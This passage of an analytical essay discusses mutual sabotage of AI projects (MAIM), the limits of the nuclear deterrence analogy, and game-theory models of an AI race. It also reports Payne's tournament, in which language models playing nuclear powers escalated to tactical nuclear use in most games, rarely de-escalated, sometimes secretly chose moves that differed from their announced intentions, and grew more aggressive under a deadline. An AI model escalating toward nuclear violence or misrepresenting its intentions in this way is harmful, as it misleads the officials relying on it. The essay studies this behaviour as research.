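The critics doubt that this exposure is enough. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND analysts' view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Fear of retaliation might also deter an attack. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so a Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American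 dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Any success would also depend on laboratories staying poorly protected. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for a rival government to see what is happening and interfere. That range is narrow, and defenders have strong reasons to tighten security beyond it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is promising because the threat of sabotage slows both sides down, but warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, the only remaining threat would be missiles. That would remove the mild early steps that make MAIM look manageable.

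### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks, or may lack, most of them. The table shows five of the seven.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear act to respond to | A missile launch | Gradual progress |
| Warning | Radar and satellites | Secret or scattered projects |
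| Knowing who did it | Usually obvious | Possibly impossible |
| Retaliation that survives an attack | Very likely | Unknown |
| Weapons that stay under control | Inert until someone fires them | Might act on their own |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these comparisons are irrelevant. Under their scheme, a rival would disrupt an AI project before it became dangerous, so the scheme doesn't depend on retaliation. It also doesn't depend on identifying the culprit, because sabotage would ruin a training run whoever carried it out. They compare the scheme to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

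This answers the objection but makes MAIM less like mutual destruction. Mutual destruction deterred governments from using weapons that both already had, and each could wait because its own missiles would survive a first strike. MAIM would stop a government from acquiring a capability, by force if necessary. Its closest Cold War parallel is therefore the ultimatum over Soviet atomic plants that William Laurence proposed in 1948. The Soviet Union built its arsenal, and the war that advocates of preventive war had predicted did not follow. Mazarr similarly complains that MAIM "inverts" the logic that kept the nuclear peace. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

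Schelling advised protecting weapons and leaving cities exposed, but it is unclear which of the two a data centre resembles. If a country could still strike back after losing its data centres, they are like cities, hostages that both sides have reason to spare. If its AI also ran its cyber forces and defences, a successful first strike on the data centres would disarm it, and leaving them exposed would be like crowding bombers onto an open airfield. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid hardening data centres in ways that a rival might see as an escalation. That advice is sound in the first case but dangerous in the second, which becomes more likely as AI takes on more military work.

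The case for sabotage also depends on whether superintelligence would bring domination. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that it would not. No AI could test a disarming strike on a nuclear power in advance, and the defender could respond with decoys, isolated networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right and the loss to a government that falls behind is 30 instead of 100, the threshold for sabotage rises from 20% to 67%. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate for IAPS, adds that the danger depends on the size of the gap between two countries' AI systems. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would have little to fear.

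Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection explains why Fearon's argument may not be enough to keep the peace. He thinks preventive attack is the most relevant way an AI race could cause a war, and that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than the facts. A government that wrongly expected its rival to become invincible could attack first to prevent that. The contributors disagree about what would reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the greatest risk, so faster and more open progress might help. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety.

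RAND researchers have proposed protecting the AI industry, much as Wohlstetter advised protecting bombers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr would combine resilience with a formal American and Chinese promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. However, he assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, and he concedes that a single sudden threshold could change leaders' calculations. Resilience also protects whoever is ahead, which may not reassure a frightened rival.

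Wildeford and Delaney also complain that it is hard to tell whether *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts mutual sabotage or recommends it. A commenter defending the paper under their article admits that this could have been clearer, and says the paper describes a vulnerability that already exists and then urges governments to preserve it. The description and the recommendation need different evidence. Schelling explained why a leader might gain by seeming mad, but advised American presidents against it. Similarly, a forecast that China might attack data centres is a reason to prepare for an attack, but not necessarily to adopt the same policy.

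### The race as a game

Most of the game theory in this debate consists of very small models. Levinson (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness*, starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If "defect" means racing to superintelligence, both countries race and each get 1.

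That result assumes that nothing goes wrong. Suppose that a race by either or both countries has some chance of ending in a disaster that costs each of them 20. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint only if the chance of disaster is below 8%. At 10%, racing alone is worth 2.5 and mutual restraint is worth 3, so neither country gains by breaking it. But if one country races, the other still does better by racing too, getting −1.1 rather than −2. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race, like the version of the Soviet-American confrontation in which both governments preferred peace. If the disaster costs only 5, the threshold rises to 20%.

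Nobody knows the real figures. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, lists prominent people in the field who put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. He argues that these numbers express personal confidence and should not be treated like lottery odds, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them. In the small model above, whether somebody who believes 10% should race or hold back depends on how bad they think the disaster would be, so the model is still useful for finding out which guess matters.

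The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes a stronger claim, that MAIM is "demonstrably false" because it does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. This can't be true in general, because Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, though the players may have to choose at random. The numbers used earlier for a narrow demand even give an equilibrium without random choices, in which the leader doesn't attempt a recursion because the follower would sabotage it. The post's warning that uncertainty would lead to miscalculation is more convincing.

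Another approach changes the payoffs by punishing the defector. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained. In Levinson's table a lone defector gains 2, so a penalty of more than 2 that was sure to be carried out would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did. If the penalty had only a one-in-four chance of being carried out, it would need to be more than 8.

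Governments may be unable to punish a country that has just built a superintelligence. Manheim answers that the future AI is itself a participant, and that the agreement would show it what to do about the defection that created it. This assumes that the AI has roughly human values, takes the agreement as a guide, and can act against its makers. Makers with full control could tell the AI to ignore the agreement, and an AI with badly wrong values would have no reason to follow it.

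*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites recent experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated systems could also make nuclear threats more credible by leaving people less control. Strategists have wanted such a system since Schelling wrote about commitment. The Soviet Dead Hand would have been one if its automatic trigger ever existed, but it would also have carried out its threat after a false alarm.

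### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also begun to have AI systems play out simulated crises. Payne, a professor at King's College London, describes two earlier studies of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne thought such studies were too short or too simple to show how reputations develop.

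He therefore ran a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

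At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a forty-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The rates for individual models are lower because in some games only one side used them.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached at least a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
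| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all its games with a deadline, and its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%. Payne warns safety testers that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another. He also admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. The win rates come from only four and eight games, respectively.

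Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did little to restrain the models. By contrast, the human players in the political games at RAND and MIT almost never used nuclear weapons. But Payne's game had a menu of moves, a score for territory and a winner, which makes it more like the mathematicians' version of RAND's Cold War game than the social scientists'. Without people playing Payne's game, it is impossible to tell how much of the violence came from the models and how much from the rules.

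Some of the behaviour also came from the instructions. Payne counts the models' talk of closing windows of opportunity as support for the theory that rising and declining powers take risks, but one scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again". The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable, and Gemini then explained its unpredictability as a deliberate strategy. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War strategic literature in their training data to see tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If so, they learned the strategists' arguments without having a fear of nuclear war to set against them. Payne couldn't test this explanation because he had no access to how the companies trained the models.

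The tournament therefore gives little evidence of how often a government advised by AI would use nuclear weapons. But it shows that these models, which newer ones have since replaced, could recommend nuclear use in fluent strategic language, and that a change in framing could reverse their behaviour. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he wants to use them to explore crises once researchers know where they differ from people.

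Officials would still decide how to use such a system's advice. They could ignore a cautious AI adviser, as McNamara ignored the SIGMA games, or suppress its findings, as Marshal Kulikov did with his analysts' models. An official who already wanted to escalate could rerun the simulation with a deadline to try to get more aggressive advice.
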